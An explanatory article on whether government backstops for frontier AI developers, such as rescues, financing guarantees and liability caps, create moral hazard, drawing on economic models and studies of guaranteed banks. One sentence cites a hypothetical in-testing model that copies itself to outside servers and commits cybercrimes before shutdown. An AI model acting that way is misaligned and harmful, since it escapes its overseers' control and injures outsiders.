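# Moral hazard from government backstops for frontier AI developers

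## What a government backstop is and how it could encourage risk

A government backstop is any promise by the state, stated or merely expected, to absorb losses that a private firm or its lenders would otherwise bear. Governments have long backed banks in this way. Since 2025, politicians, investors and campaigners have argued over whether the US government would, or should, do the same for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If managers and lenders know in advance that taxpayers will pay when a company runs out of money, or when one of its systems causes more damage than it can cover, they may act differently years before anything goes wrong.

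Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. A person who has insured a phone against breakage, for example, has less reason to buy a case for it. Insurers counter this by making customers pay the first part of each claim, charging careless customers more, and refusing to pay out for gross negligence. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer who does enough of this can leave its customers more careful than they were without insurance. The argument suits Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, but it is also standard in the economics of insurance. When the state acts as insurer, it often charges no premium and carries out no inspections, so its cover lacks these checks on risk-taking.

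### Three ways the state could bear the loss

The most familiar form of backstop is money for the firm or its lenders. In a rescue, the government lends to a failing company, buys its shares or takes over its debts. With a financing guarantee, the government promises in advance to repay the lenders if the company cannot. The company can then borrow more cheaply because the public bears the risk of default, and the government spends no cash unless the company defaults. This kind of help was at issue in November 2025, when an OpenAI executive's use of the word "backstop" set off a public argument. Trout points out that favourable government loans or contracts after a disaster can have a similar effect without anyone calling them a bailout.

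Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give five percent of their equity to US public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Public ownership differs from a backstop because a shareholder gains when the company does well but has no duty to cover its debts. Still, a government that owns part of a company would have one more reason to save it.

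The state can also change what a developer owes to the people it harms. A liability cap sets a legal maximum on the damages a firm must pay for an accident. A liability shield frees the firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's damages. When the state provides the indemnity, taxpayers bear the loss. Under a cap or a shield, victims bear any loss the firm doesn't have to pay, unless the state decides to compensate them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined a cap with a public indemnity for nuclear power.

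Finally, the government may respond to a disaster without charging the developer. If an AI system disabled a power grid, public agencies would contain the damage and look after the people affected, whoever was at fault. They would do this for the victims, but the developer would also benefit because it would have less reason to pay for its own emergency preparations. Moral hazard created by the expectation of free government relief is called charity hazard. How much of the relief is free depends on how much of its costs the government later recovers. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the companies responsible received little free relief in the end, though they relied on public emergency services and funds in the meantime.

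### Financial risk and safety risk

A developer can take financial risks and safety risks. It takes a financial risk when it borrows heavily or commits to data centres it will need only if its revenue multiplies. Shareholders and lenders lose money if the plan fails. It takes a safety risk when it trains or releases a system with too little care, where care means what a firm spends or forgoes to make harm to others less likely. Those harmed may include people who never did business with the company. One of Trout's examples is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

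Customers punish some kinds of carelessness even without legal liability. A company whose coding tool keeps wrecking its clients' software will lose those clients. The victims in the cybercrime example aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere, so the developer's incentive to be careful depends much more on the threat of paying damages. A liability cap therefore probably matters most for accidents that injure outsiders, and least for the everyday failures that drive buyers to a competitor.

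Rules that limit financial risk can fail to limit safety risk, and vice versa. A cap on borrowing would restrain a developer that wants to build too many data centres, but not one that has no debt and plenty of shareholders' money and skips its safety tests. Similarly, a company could pass every mandatory safety test and still go bankrupt on its leases. Forms of state support also differ in which risk they cover. A financing guarantee protects lenders from weak revenue but leaves the developer liable for harm, whereas a liability cap gives lenders no protection from weak revenue.

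The two kinds of risk interact when the company might fail. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail either because its profits are poor or because it has to pay for an accident. The owners want the firm to survive, since failure costs them its future profits as well as its present assets. If an accident is the main threat, they can take more care than is efficient, going past the point at which one more dollar of precaution saves one dollar of expected harm. If poor profits are the main threat, they take less care than is efficient, because spending on precautions brings bankruptcy closer. Studies that Trout cites find less safe products or more workplace injuries at financially distressed firms, although a lack of cash could also explain this.

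A backstop could therefore encourage or discourage caution, depending on which failures it covers. A developer that no longer fears failing through weak sales might have more room to spend on safety, but one that no longer fears failing through an accident loses a reason to be careful. A general expectation of rescue would have both effects, and the model alone doesn't show which would be larger for an AI company. The model was also designed for pollution, where precaution is purely an expense, whereas some of an AI developer's safety work makes its product better and easier to sell.

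Both kinds of loss appeared together in October 2026 at Character.ai, a company whose chatbots play characters for their users. It is not a frontier developer, but its bankruptcy shows what happens without a backstop. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and had faced several lawsuits from families, some of whom alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had settled five of the cases earlier in the year. In its court filings, the company partly blamed legal costs, but it also described a business that could not have sustained itself even without them, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The company is now seeking a buyer under court supervision,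 and Disney has offered $20 million for some of its intellectual property. Anyone with an unpaid claim must rely on the proceeds or on any insurance.

### Insolvency and the expectation of rescue

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. A solvent firm can still run short of cash if it can't sell its assets quickly enough to pay its debts on time. A loan can solve a cash shortage but only postpones the problem of insolvency, so Bagehot's rule, the classic guide to emergency lending by central banks, depends on the distinction. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) during the 2008 crisis, later used this distinction to explain why the investment bank Lehman Brothers was allowed to fail. Odion-Esene reported him as saying that Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan and that "we can't put capital into a firm that's insolvent."

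It would be hard to tell whether an AI developer was solvent. Much of what a young AI company owns is its algorithms, its brand and its employees' knowledge. These assets may fetch little in a bankruptcy, and the employees can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce agreements that bar them from doing so. Whether the company is worth more than its debts therefore depends mostly on a forecast of its future revenue, and people disagree about such forecasts in a panic.

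A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. Size is only one factor. Courthouse News reported that Bernanke (2010), testifying to the commission investigating the financial crisis, also pointed to a firm's complexity and the number of its connections with other firms. A government can find it hard to let a small company fail if enough other businesses depend on it.

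Such a firm has an implicit guarantee, meaning that lenders and managers expect a rescue even though nobody has promised one. Governments find this expectation very hard to remove. Bernanke told the commission, in testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Fed Chairman Testifies on Causes of the Recent Financial and Economic Crisis*, that declarations of no future help, and even legal restrictions on giving it, "will not be credible on their own". When the crisis comes, a rescue will look cheaper than a collapse, and investors know that a later administration can drop an earlier one's promise. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, urges Democrats to rule out public money for the AI industry in advance and under any circumstance. Such a pledge might lower expectations somewhat, but by Bernanke's reasoning it would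 not remove them.

If the expectation of a government rescue cannot be removed, the realistic alternative to an explicit backstop may be an implicit one. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that, because a government cannot credibly refuse to save a critical industry or help victims after a disaster, it does better to admit that it is the insurer and charge developers a fee that rises with the risk. Governments have a poor record of setting such fees. The US programme that backs terrorism insurance charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than their counterparts under similar schemes abroad. The programme did lead more firms to buy private cover, which was one of its aims.

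### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, so part of its potential liability does not deter it. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 1 in 100 chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million because it can lose no more than its assets. A precaution that costs $100 million and removes the danger would therefore be worth the money to society but not to the developer. A liability cap of $5 billion would create the same gap for a developer with $500 billion in assets. This calculation leaves out future profits, reputation and conscience, which give a real company further reasons to take care.

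How many AI companies are in this position depends on the size of the accident. Trout used $20 billion as the test because that is about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Based on 2025 figures, which the industry has since outgrown, several smaller developers probably could not, and OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would put in more money. Trout concluded that an empty threat of liability was a less important problem for the industry than the race for market share and overconfident founders. That conclusion holds for a $20 billion accident, but no company could pay for a far larger one. Trout's earlier paper notes that even governments could not pay for human extinction.

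### Who stands to gain or lose

The developer is the most visible beneficiary of a backstop, but its suppliers and lenders benefit too. Cloud companies rent it computing power and chipmakers sell it processors, so both lose a customer if it fails, and some of them also own shares in it. Lenders have financed the data centres. When a government pays a failing developer's bills, much of the money goes to these firms. This changes their incentives as well. For example, a lender that expects the state to repay its loan has less reason to ask whether the borrower's plans make sense.

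According to Trout, existing business insurance policies probably cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, although insurers have begun to write AI exclusions into their contracts. These policies are less likely to cover a catastrophe, because they typically exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. The developer bears uninsured losses until its assets run out. After that, the losses fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in, and neither group has any say in how carefully the developer works.

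As of early December 2026, no government appears to have used public money to rescue an AI developer from insolvency. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the campaigner Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now for the bailout demands that would follow a market collapse. So far, the evidence from the AI industry itself consists of requests, denials and draft laws. Other evidence has to come from economic models, banks whose debts governments have guaranteed, the terms of past emergency loans and the nuclear industry's experience with limited liability.

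## What economic theory predicts about guarantees and liability caps

The economic case against backstops starts from the point that someone who keeps the gains from a gamble and passes on the losses will accept gambles that are bad overall. Economists have worked out how strong this effect is under various assumptions and have found conditions under which it reverses.

### How a guarantee finances a losing project

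Suppose a developer with no money of its own borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, at zero interest to keep the arithmetic simple. The project returns $16 billion if demand for AI holds up and $2 billion if demand disappoints. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average return is $9 billion and the project loses $1 billion on average.

Without a guarantee, nobody will finance the project. Lenders would recover only $2 billion in the bad case, so to break even they would need the developer to repay $18 billion in the good case, which is more than the project would return.

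If the government promises to repay the lenders when the developer can't, they lend $10 billion and ask only for that amount back. The owners keep $6 billion in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one, so they expect to gain $3 billion. The public pays $8 billion in the bad case, an expected loss of $4 billion. The project still loses $1 billion on average, but the owners, who decide whether to build it, now expect to profit.

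The guarantee also distorts the choice between projects. A data centre that costs $10 billion and is certain to return $11 billion would earn the owners $1 billion, but they would still prefer the gamble, which earns them $3 billion on average at the public's expense.

The result depends on how much the developer borrows. The owners' expected gain falls by $500 million for each $1 billion of their own money they put in, reaching zero when they put in $6 billion. A free guarantee on debt is therefore most dangerous when a company relies on borrowing. It has less effect on a company that raises money by selling shares, unless the shareholders expect a rescue too.

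### How limited losses reduce spending on safety

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders, and a precaution that costs $300 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But the developer compares the $300 million with its own expected savings, which depend on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

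| Most the developer can lose | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Yearly expected loss without the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (all of the harm) | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $20 billion (everything it has) | $100 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion (a liability cap) | $5 million | $10 million |
| Nothing (owners fully protected) | $0 | $0 |

The developer buys the $300 million precaution only if it has at least $60 billion to lose. A company with $20 billion would skip it with or without the cap, so the cap changes only that company's decisions about precautions that cost between $5 million and $100 million. A company worth hundreds of billions would buy the $300 million precaution under full liability and skip it under the cap. In this example, the cap weakens the incentives of the richest developers most, although people often defend liability caps as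 protection for small firms.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general condition. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident would do. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible, which means spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

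−p′(x) × h = 1

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. But it can't pay more than it has. If L is the most it can lose, a firm that is neutral about risk stops spending where

−p′(x) × L = 1

In Shavell's model, L is what the firm pays if harm occurs, which is either the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A liability cap limits L in the same way, so L becomes the smallest of the harm, the assets and the cap. The firm takes more care as L rises. If L is so small that the first dollar of care saves the firm less than a dollar in expected liability, it spends nothing on care.

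A developer's spending on precautions can fall to zero even when it still has billions of dollars to lose. If the developer could buy precautions in any amount, and every $300 million halved the remaining chance of an accident, the best spending for society would be about $360 million a year. A developer with $60 billion to lose would spend about $140 million, and one with less than about $43 billion to lose would spend nothing.

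Limited losses also affect whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity at all. With the precaution, running the systems costs society $800 million a year in safety spending and remaining expected harm, so they are worth running only if they bring in more than that. The developer with $20 billion to lose would run them without the precaution for any benefit above $200 million. Under the $1 billion cap, it would do so for any benefit above $10 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

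The effect of liability also depends on the rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. Taking that care therefore eliminates the expected payment, whereas under strict liability it only makes the payment less likely. If the law required the $300 million precaution, a developer with more than $30 billion to lose would buy it, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. With the $1 billion cap, the developer would still skip the precaution, because ignoring the requirement would cost it only $10 million a year on average. A negligence rule also does less than strict liability to discourage dangerous activities, since a firm that complies pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

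Shavell also analysed firms that must buy full insurance, which is the part of the model closest to a public indemnity. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and adjusts the premium to match, the firm takes the right amount. If the insurer can't, the firm takes no care at all. It would be more careful with no insurance, because its own assets would be at risk. A government that covers a developer's liabilities for free, or for a flat fee, is in the same position as the insurer that can't observe care. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets is an alternative, but it can shut out firms whose activities are worthwhile (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*).

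However, victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on care, so a firm with limited assets effectively gets some of its care at a discount. Trout credits this point to economist Randolph Beard and notes that it matters little when accidents are rare. In the example, the discount on the $300 million precaution would be about $1.5 million. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms took less care when they could not pay for the harm.

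### Why governments struggle to promise no rescue

A government could prevent these distortions by refusing all help, but only if everyone believed it would refuse. Refusing is the best policy before a company borrows, but often not after the company has failed. Suppose the data centre project has failed, and the developer's default would do $20 billion of damage to its suppliers and other borrowers. Paying the lenders $8 billion now looks cheap. But if the lenders had been sure the government would refuse, they would never have lent the money, and there would have been no failure.

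Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses exist, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. People who understand this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. A government that chooses the best policy at each moment ignores how its later policy affects people's earlier decisions, because by then those decisions have been made and seem irrelevant.

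Kydland and Prescott stress that even policymakers who care about the whole future may do worse than they could, because nothing binds their successors to do what the earlier policymakers wanted people to expect. In the flood example, a law against building on the plain would work. By analogy, limits on a developer's borrowing or minimum safety standards might be easier to maintain than a promise to be harsh in a crisis.

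The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed a related problem in socialist economies, where loss-making state firms never shut down. He called it the soft budget constraint. Firms that could count on more money hardly responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to general shortages, according to an appreciation by Gérard Roland in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021). The damage comes from everyday decisions rather than dramatic gambles. For example, an AI developer that counted on rescue would have less reason to bargain over the price of chips or electricity. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), Kornai objected to applying the idea only to socialist firms.

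*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) treats the soft budget as a failure of commitment. For example, a backer might spend $5 billion on a project and then learn that it needs another $3 billion and will be worth only $4 billion when finished. The backer should not have started, but with the $5 billion already spent, it does better to finish. Managers who foresee this have less reason to avoid such projects. Private backers can have the same problem, so a cloud company with a large stake in a developer might keep paying even if the government never would.

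In the flood example, the government would probably not have built a dam for one house. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) presents a model in which the number of banks in trouble also matters. Banks choose how much short-term debt to take on, which lets them grow but leaves them short of cash if a shock hits. The government can respond by making borrowing cheaper for everyone. Part of the harm from doing so is the same however many banks need help, since cheap credit also finances bad projects elsewhere and the government loses credibility for the next crisis. The government will accept that harm only if enough banks are in trouble.

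Suppose an intervention costs the public $30 billion regardless of how many firms it saves, and each collapse would do $10 billion of damage. The government will let two firms fail but will rescue four, so a firm is safer if it fails alongside others. A cautious firm gives up profits in good times and gains little in bad times, because the government steps in for everyone. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In their model, banks even choose to expose themselves to the same shocks as their rivals, although standard finance theory predicts that a firm would rather do well when others do badly. Breaking up large banks does not help in this model, because the problem is the total amount of shared risk, not the size of any one bank. The remedy is to limit short-term debt, starting with the firms that the government would be most tempted to save.

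AI developers already share one large risk, since they all need demand to grow fast enough to pay for their computing power. It is less clear that the rest of the model fits them, because it relies on help that the government can't target precisely, and a government could lend to a single AI developer. Farhi and Tirole get similar results when the government can also pay banks directly, but this is because it can't tell which banks are in trouble. There are only a handful of AI developers, so officials could at least examine each one. Politics might still produce the same pattern, because saving an industry is easier to defend to voters than saving one company.

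### When protection can make a firm more careful

Some models find that guarantees can reduce risk-taking. In *Bank Bailouts*, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) considered a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks under specified conditions, such as a severe shock to the whole economy. A bank that expects to survive such shocks has a more valuable future to lose, so it takes fewer risks of its own. In their model, this "value effect" outweighs moral hazard.

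The $300 million precaution illustrates this for a developer whose assets and future profits are together worth $70 billion if it survives. A serious accident would ruin the developer, and so would a market crash, which has a 20% chance of happening this year whatever the developer does. Because a crash may ruin the company anyway, the precaution protects only $56 billion on average. It is worth $280 million to the owners, so they don't buy it. If the government promises to save the company from a crash but not from an accident, the precaution protects the full $70 billion and is worth $350 million, so the owners buy it. If the promise also covers accidents, the precaution is worth nothing to them.

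The value effect therefore depends on a rescue that covers bad luck but not the firm's own carelessness, and on a government that keeps to those terms. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* classes this kind of policy as an activist rule, one that fixes in advance how policymakers will respond to different circumstances. But as with flood plains, the government would be tempted to extend the promise to cover an accident that threatened to bring down an important developer.

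Farhi and Tirole also studied rescues after a shock to the whole economy, but found that they increase risk rather than reduce it. The results differ mainly because Farhi and Tirole's banks choose how much to borrow, and therefore how badly a shock will hurt them, whereas Levy Yeyati and Cordella's result concerns a shock that banks can't influence. An AI developer can't prevent a crash in demand for AI, but it decides how much debt it will have when the crash comes. A promise of rescue from a market crash could therefore lead a developer to borrow more, but also to take more care over accidents. The extra debt would offset some of the extra care, because it leaves the owners with less to lose.

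Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, asked when a guarantee that protects only lenders makes a bank more careful. Part of their answer is that the guarantee can lower the bank's interest costs, which leaves its owners a larger share of the return if it succeeds and so a stronger reason to work for success. Suppose a firm's project returns $16 billion if it succeeds. If the firm owes $14 billion, its owners keep $2 billion, and raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $20 million to them. If a guarantee reduces the debt to $10 billion, they keep $6 billion, and the same improvement is worth $60 million.

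But a guarantee also weakens the discipline that lenders impose. Some lenders can see how risky a bank's choices are and charge more as the risk rises. Others set a rate based on the risk they expect and can't adjust it if the bank then behaves differently. A guarantee removes a useful check when it covers the first group, but very little when it covers the second. In the model, a larger guarantee makes the bank less careful once the first group's share of its debt exceeds the bank's own chance of failure, so the threshold is low for a fairly safe firm. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing, for example, a larger guarantee makes it less careful once those lenders hold more than 10% of its debt.

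The favourable result also assumes a fixed amount of borrowing. When Cordella and colleagues let the bank choose how much to borrow, a guarantee always led to more debt and more risk. Regulators limit how much banks can borrow relative to their own capital, but AI developers face no such rule, so the unfavourable result fits them better. In the model, protecting shareholders or managers always makes them less careful, because they control the risk.

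Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, offer another reason a rescue might help. Prudence is less rewarding for a bank when other banks' failures can cause it to fail anyway. A rescue that stops this contagion restores the reward. The effect is strongest when contagion is a serious danger and the rescued banks profit little from the rescue. A careful AI developer could face something similar if a rival's collapse frightened lenders away from the whole industry.

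A different argument concerns companies already close to ruin. If a developer is worth only $2 billion, it loses $2 billion whether a court orders it to pay $3 billion or $100 billion, so neither raising its potential liability beyond $2 billion nor capping it anywhere above that amount changes how careful it is. Evans and Gilpatric's model predicts that when poor profits are the main threat, such a firm takes even less care than its small assets would suggest. The model assumes that profits cluster around one likely value, which they acknowledge may not suit a firm whose major new product will either succeed or flop. Many AI developers look like this kind of firm, for which having more assets doesn't always mean taking more care.

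The argument from ruin is correct for nearly bankrupt companies but not for rich ones, whose behaviour still responds to extra liability. It also gives a reason to keep developers away from bankruptcy. If new money raised the struggling developer's value from $2 billion to $20 billion, halving the risk of an accident would be worth $100 million to its owners instead of $10 million. That holds only if the owners don't expect to be rescued after an accident.

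### Harm that nobody could pay for

If the harm in the safety example were $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, halving a 1% risk would be worth $500 billion a year to society. To a developer with $20 billion to lose, it would still be worth only $100 million a year, because the company would pay just one dollar in every 5,000 of the damage. Removing a liability cap would hardly narrow that gap. A government couldn't compensate the victims either, so charging developers for public cover would work as a tax on dangerous activity, as Trout notes, rather than as a way to build up a fund for claims.

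The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages for smaller accidents to deter the largest ones. If a minor accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. For example, suppose a practice carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 5 chance of a minor accident that reveals the danger. Adding $5 billion to the damages for the minor accident would make the developer bear the full expected loss, and a company with $20 billion could pay. If the chance of such an accident were only 1 in 100, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion, which the company could not pay. Even in the first case, a liability cap of $1 billion would prevent the court from adding the $5 billion, unless the cap exempted punitive damages.

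Trout doubts that the proposal would work. Punitive damages of this kind might violate the constitutional right to due process, minor accidents that reliably signal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find, and juries would have to guess at the probabilities. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. Trout prefers a risk-based fee, which could be charged before any accident but would require someone to estimate the probability of events that have never happened.

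### Rivals, overconfidence and founders' motives

All these models assume that firms know the risks they are taking. If a founder believes the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident is 0.1% when it is really 1%, halving that chance seems worth only $50 million, even if the firm is fully liable and has enough assets to pay. The founder turns down the $300 million precaution, and removing a backstop wouldn't change that. Trout cites research showing that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero, and that managers, who tend to stay in a post for only a few years, have little reason to prevent accidents that will probably happen after they leave.

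Competition can also outweigh the effects of liability. Suppose the precaution delays a new model by a month and $2 billion of profit goes to a rival. Full liability makes the precaution worth $500 million to the developer, far less than the profit it would lose. The delay costs society much less than $2 billion, because customers can buy a similar product from the rival. Each company would also prefer that someone else pay for safety research, because its costs come early and competitors can often use the results. A backstop could intensify the race by providing cheap money for larger bets, or ease it by letting companies survive in second place. None of the models here includes both effects.

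Finally, the models mostly assume that a company's decisions depend on its owners' financial interests. Some founders may care more about being first to build a powerful system than about profit, and a limit on their financial losses would hardly affect them. Others may fear a catastrophe whatever its financial effect on them, and take more care than any court would demand. Many would also hate to lose control of their company, so they would still want to avoid a rescue that repays the lenders but replaces the management.

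## What studies of guaranteed banks have measured

The economic models leave open whether a guarantee makes a firm more or less careful. Economists have tried to answer this with data on banks, which governments have guaranteed and rescued often enough for statistical study. But most rescues happen in a crisis, when banks' risks are changing anyway, so the effect of the rescue is hard to separate from that of the crisis. The best studies avoid this problem by using a guarantee that changed for an unrelated reason, or by comparing banks that received help with similar banks that asked for it and were refused.

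### German savings banks that lost their guarantee

Until 2001, state guarantees meant that Germany's savings banks could not legally become insolvent. Private banks complained of unfair competition, the dispute reached the European Court of Justice, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered an end to the guarantees. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, treated this change as a natural experiment because no banking crisis had prompted it. They compared lending in 1996–2000 with lending in 2001–2006, using the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks.

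Gropp and colleagues measured each customer's riskiness with a Z-score, an index built from accounting ratios such as profits and sales relative to assets. A higher score means a safer borrower. After the guarantees ended, the average score was 7.7% higher and the average loan 17.5% smaller. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter with new ones. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest above the risk-free rate, although they were safer. That figure is less certain than the other two, which barely changed between versions of the study, because it was only 0.46 percentage points in the first version, circulated in 2010.

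Germany went into recession in 2002, which might have made any bank more cautious. Gropp and colleagues therefore looked at 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee, and found no similar change. They had no data on those banks' individual customers, so this comparison uses cruder, bank-level measures of risk. They also found that the savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had created moral hazard. Part of that may be chance, since a bank with unusually risky customers in one period will often have more ordinary ones in the next.

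Yields on savings banks' bonds rose right after the announcement, while yields on other banks' bonds did not, so investors had evidently been relying on the guarantee.

These banks were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, so few people would have expected a rescue once the formal guarantee ended. Lenders to a very large company might still expect help after a government withdrew its guarantee. The savings banks also lost their protection gradually. Until July 2005 they could issue guaranteed debt, provided it fell due by the end of 2015, so the study mostly measures how they prepared for losing the guarantee.

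The study doesn't show whether the loans the banks stopped making were bad. German savings banks have a legal duty to give local firms easy access to credit, and some of the customers they cut off may have had good projects. A guarantee can increase a bank's risk without financing projects that lose money on average, as in the earlier data centre example.

### Banks that expected a rescue

A bank may also take more risk because it expects a rescue that nobody has promised. This is harder to study because every rescued bank was in trouble beforehand. In a simple comparison, rescued banks would look riskier than others even if the prospect of rescue had not led them to take more risk.

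Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, first used records of German banks from 1995 to 2006 to estimate how likely each bank was to receive new capital if it got into trouble. This likelihood depended partly on regional politics. For example, rescues were less common around state elections and more common in states that had rescued many banks the year before. They then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

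Dam and Koetter found that banks with a higher expectation of rescue were more likely to get into serious distress. The yearly probability of distress was 6.6% for banks one standard deviation below the average expectation and 9.4% for banks one standard deviation above it. In their 2011 draft, which covered 3,517 banks and found a slightly larger effect, these two levels corresponded to about a 38% and about an 89% chance of rescue. A very large increase in expectations therefore made distress about 1.4 times as common, though even banks with the higher expectation avoided it in most years.

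The method assumes that regional politics affects rescues but doesn't directly affect how much risk banks take. That could be wrong for savings banks, because local politicians often sit on their supervisory boards and might push for more lending before an election. But the effect became larger when Dam and Koetter left savings banks out. A bigger problem with applying the result to government backstops is that the rescue money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations. Banks that pay for each other's rescues have a reason to watch each other, while taxpayers have no comparable way to watch the firms they protect.

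Dam and Koetter also checked whether supervisors could weaken the effect. Warnings made no difference, and neither did restrictions such as a ban on paying dividends. Fines reduced the effect under almost every measure of risk they tried. Actions aimed at managers, such as limiting their responsibilities or sending in a supervisory officer, reduced it only when they measured risk by official distress.

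*Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a study of 781 banks in 90 countries, found that banks more likely to receive government support had more debt and riskier assets. So did banks whose competitors were more likely to receive support. This fits Farhi and Tirole's argument that firms take the same risks as each other when they expect the government to save them together, but it could also mean that countries with more generous governments have riskier banks for other reasons. The failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 reduced this risk-taking only briefly.

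### The 2008 rescue of US banks

In October 2008, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Capital Purchase Program, the largest part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). It invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) studied 521 publicly traded banks, leaving out 17 of the largest because regulators had treated them differently. Of the 521, 416 applied and the government approved 329, so Duchin and Sosyura could compare approved banks with applicants that were refused.

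The study also used data on nearly all US mortgage applications, including rejected ones, to distinguish changes in a bank's standards from changes in its customers. Approved banks lent to riskier borrowers than refused banks did, but didn't lend more. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with refused banks. The average interest rate on their loans, a sign of how risky the borrowers were, rose by 23.1% relative to that at refused banks. They also moved money out of Treasury bonds and into riskier securities.

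The approved banks nevertheless looked safer to regulators. Their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything, rose by 13.6% as a share of assets relative to refused banks. Most of the added risk came from the banks choosing riskier loans and securities within the same regulatory category, which the official ratios didn't reflect. Duchin and Sosyura estimated that the approved banks' risk of default rose by 21.4% relative to refused banks, so the riskier assets more than offset the extra capital.

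A bank that has just received capital can absorb more losses, so taking more risk afterward need not be moral hazard. But Duchin and Sosyura found a similar shift among approved banks that never took the money. This suggests that approval mattered more than cash, perhaps because approved banks expected the government to protect them in the future. The main doubt is that the Treasury may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching similar banks and by using political connections to predict approval, and their conclusions hardly changed.

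Later work on a longer period had similar results. According to Esade's *Risky business*, Del Viva and colleagues studied US banks from 1980 to 2014 and concluded that bailouts encouraged risk-taking at the banks that received them.

*Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017) studied the same programme and found a more favourable result. It measured how much each bank added to the risk of the whole financial system collapsing. One measure was the capital a bank would lack in a severe market crash, as a percentage of its equity. Between 2005 and 2012, this shortfall fell by 63 percentage points at banks that received TARP money, relative to those that didn't. The improvement came almost entirely from lower debt relative to the market value of the banks' shares, and was concentrated in larger and safer banks.

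The two findings are compatible, because a bank can take more risk and still be less likely to fail in a crash. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital and would lose $7 billion in a crash, a shortfall of $2 billion. The government adds $3 billion of capital, and the bank responds by making riskier loans, which raise its loss in a crash to $7.5 billion. It would now survive with $500 million left. If the riskier loans had raised the loss to $11 billion instead, the shortfall would have grown to $3 billion. Duchin and Sosyura's estimate of default risk suggests that many of the banks they studied were closer to the second case. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that the banks most important to the system were closer to the first, at least during the crisis.

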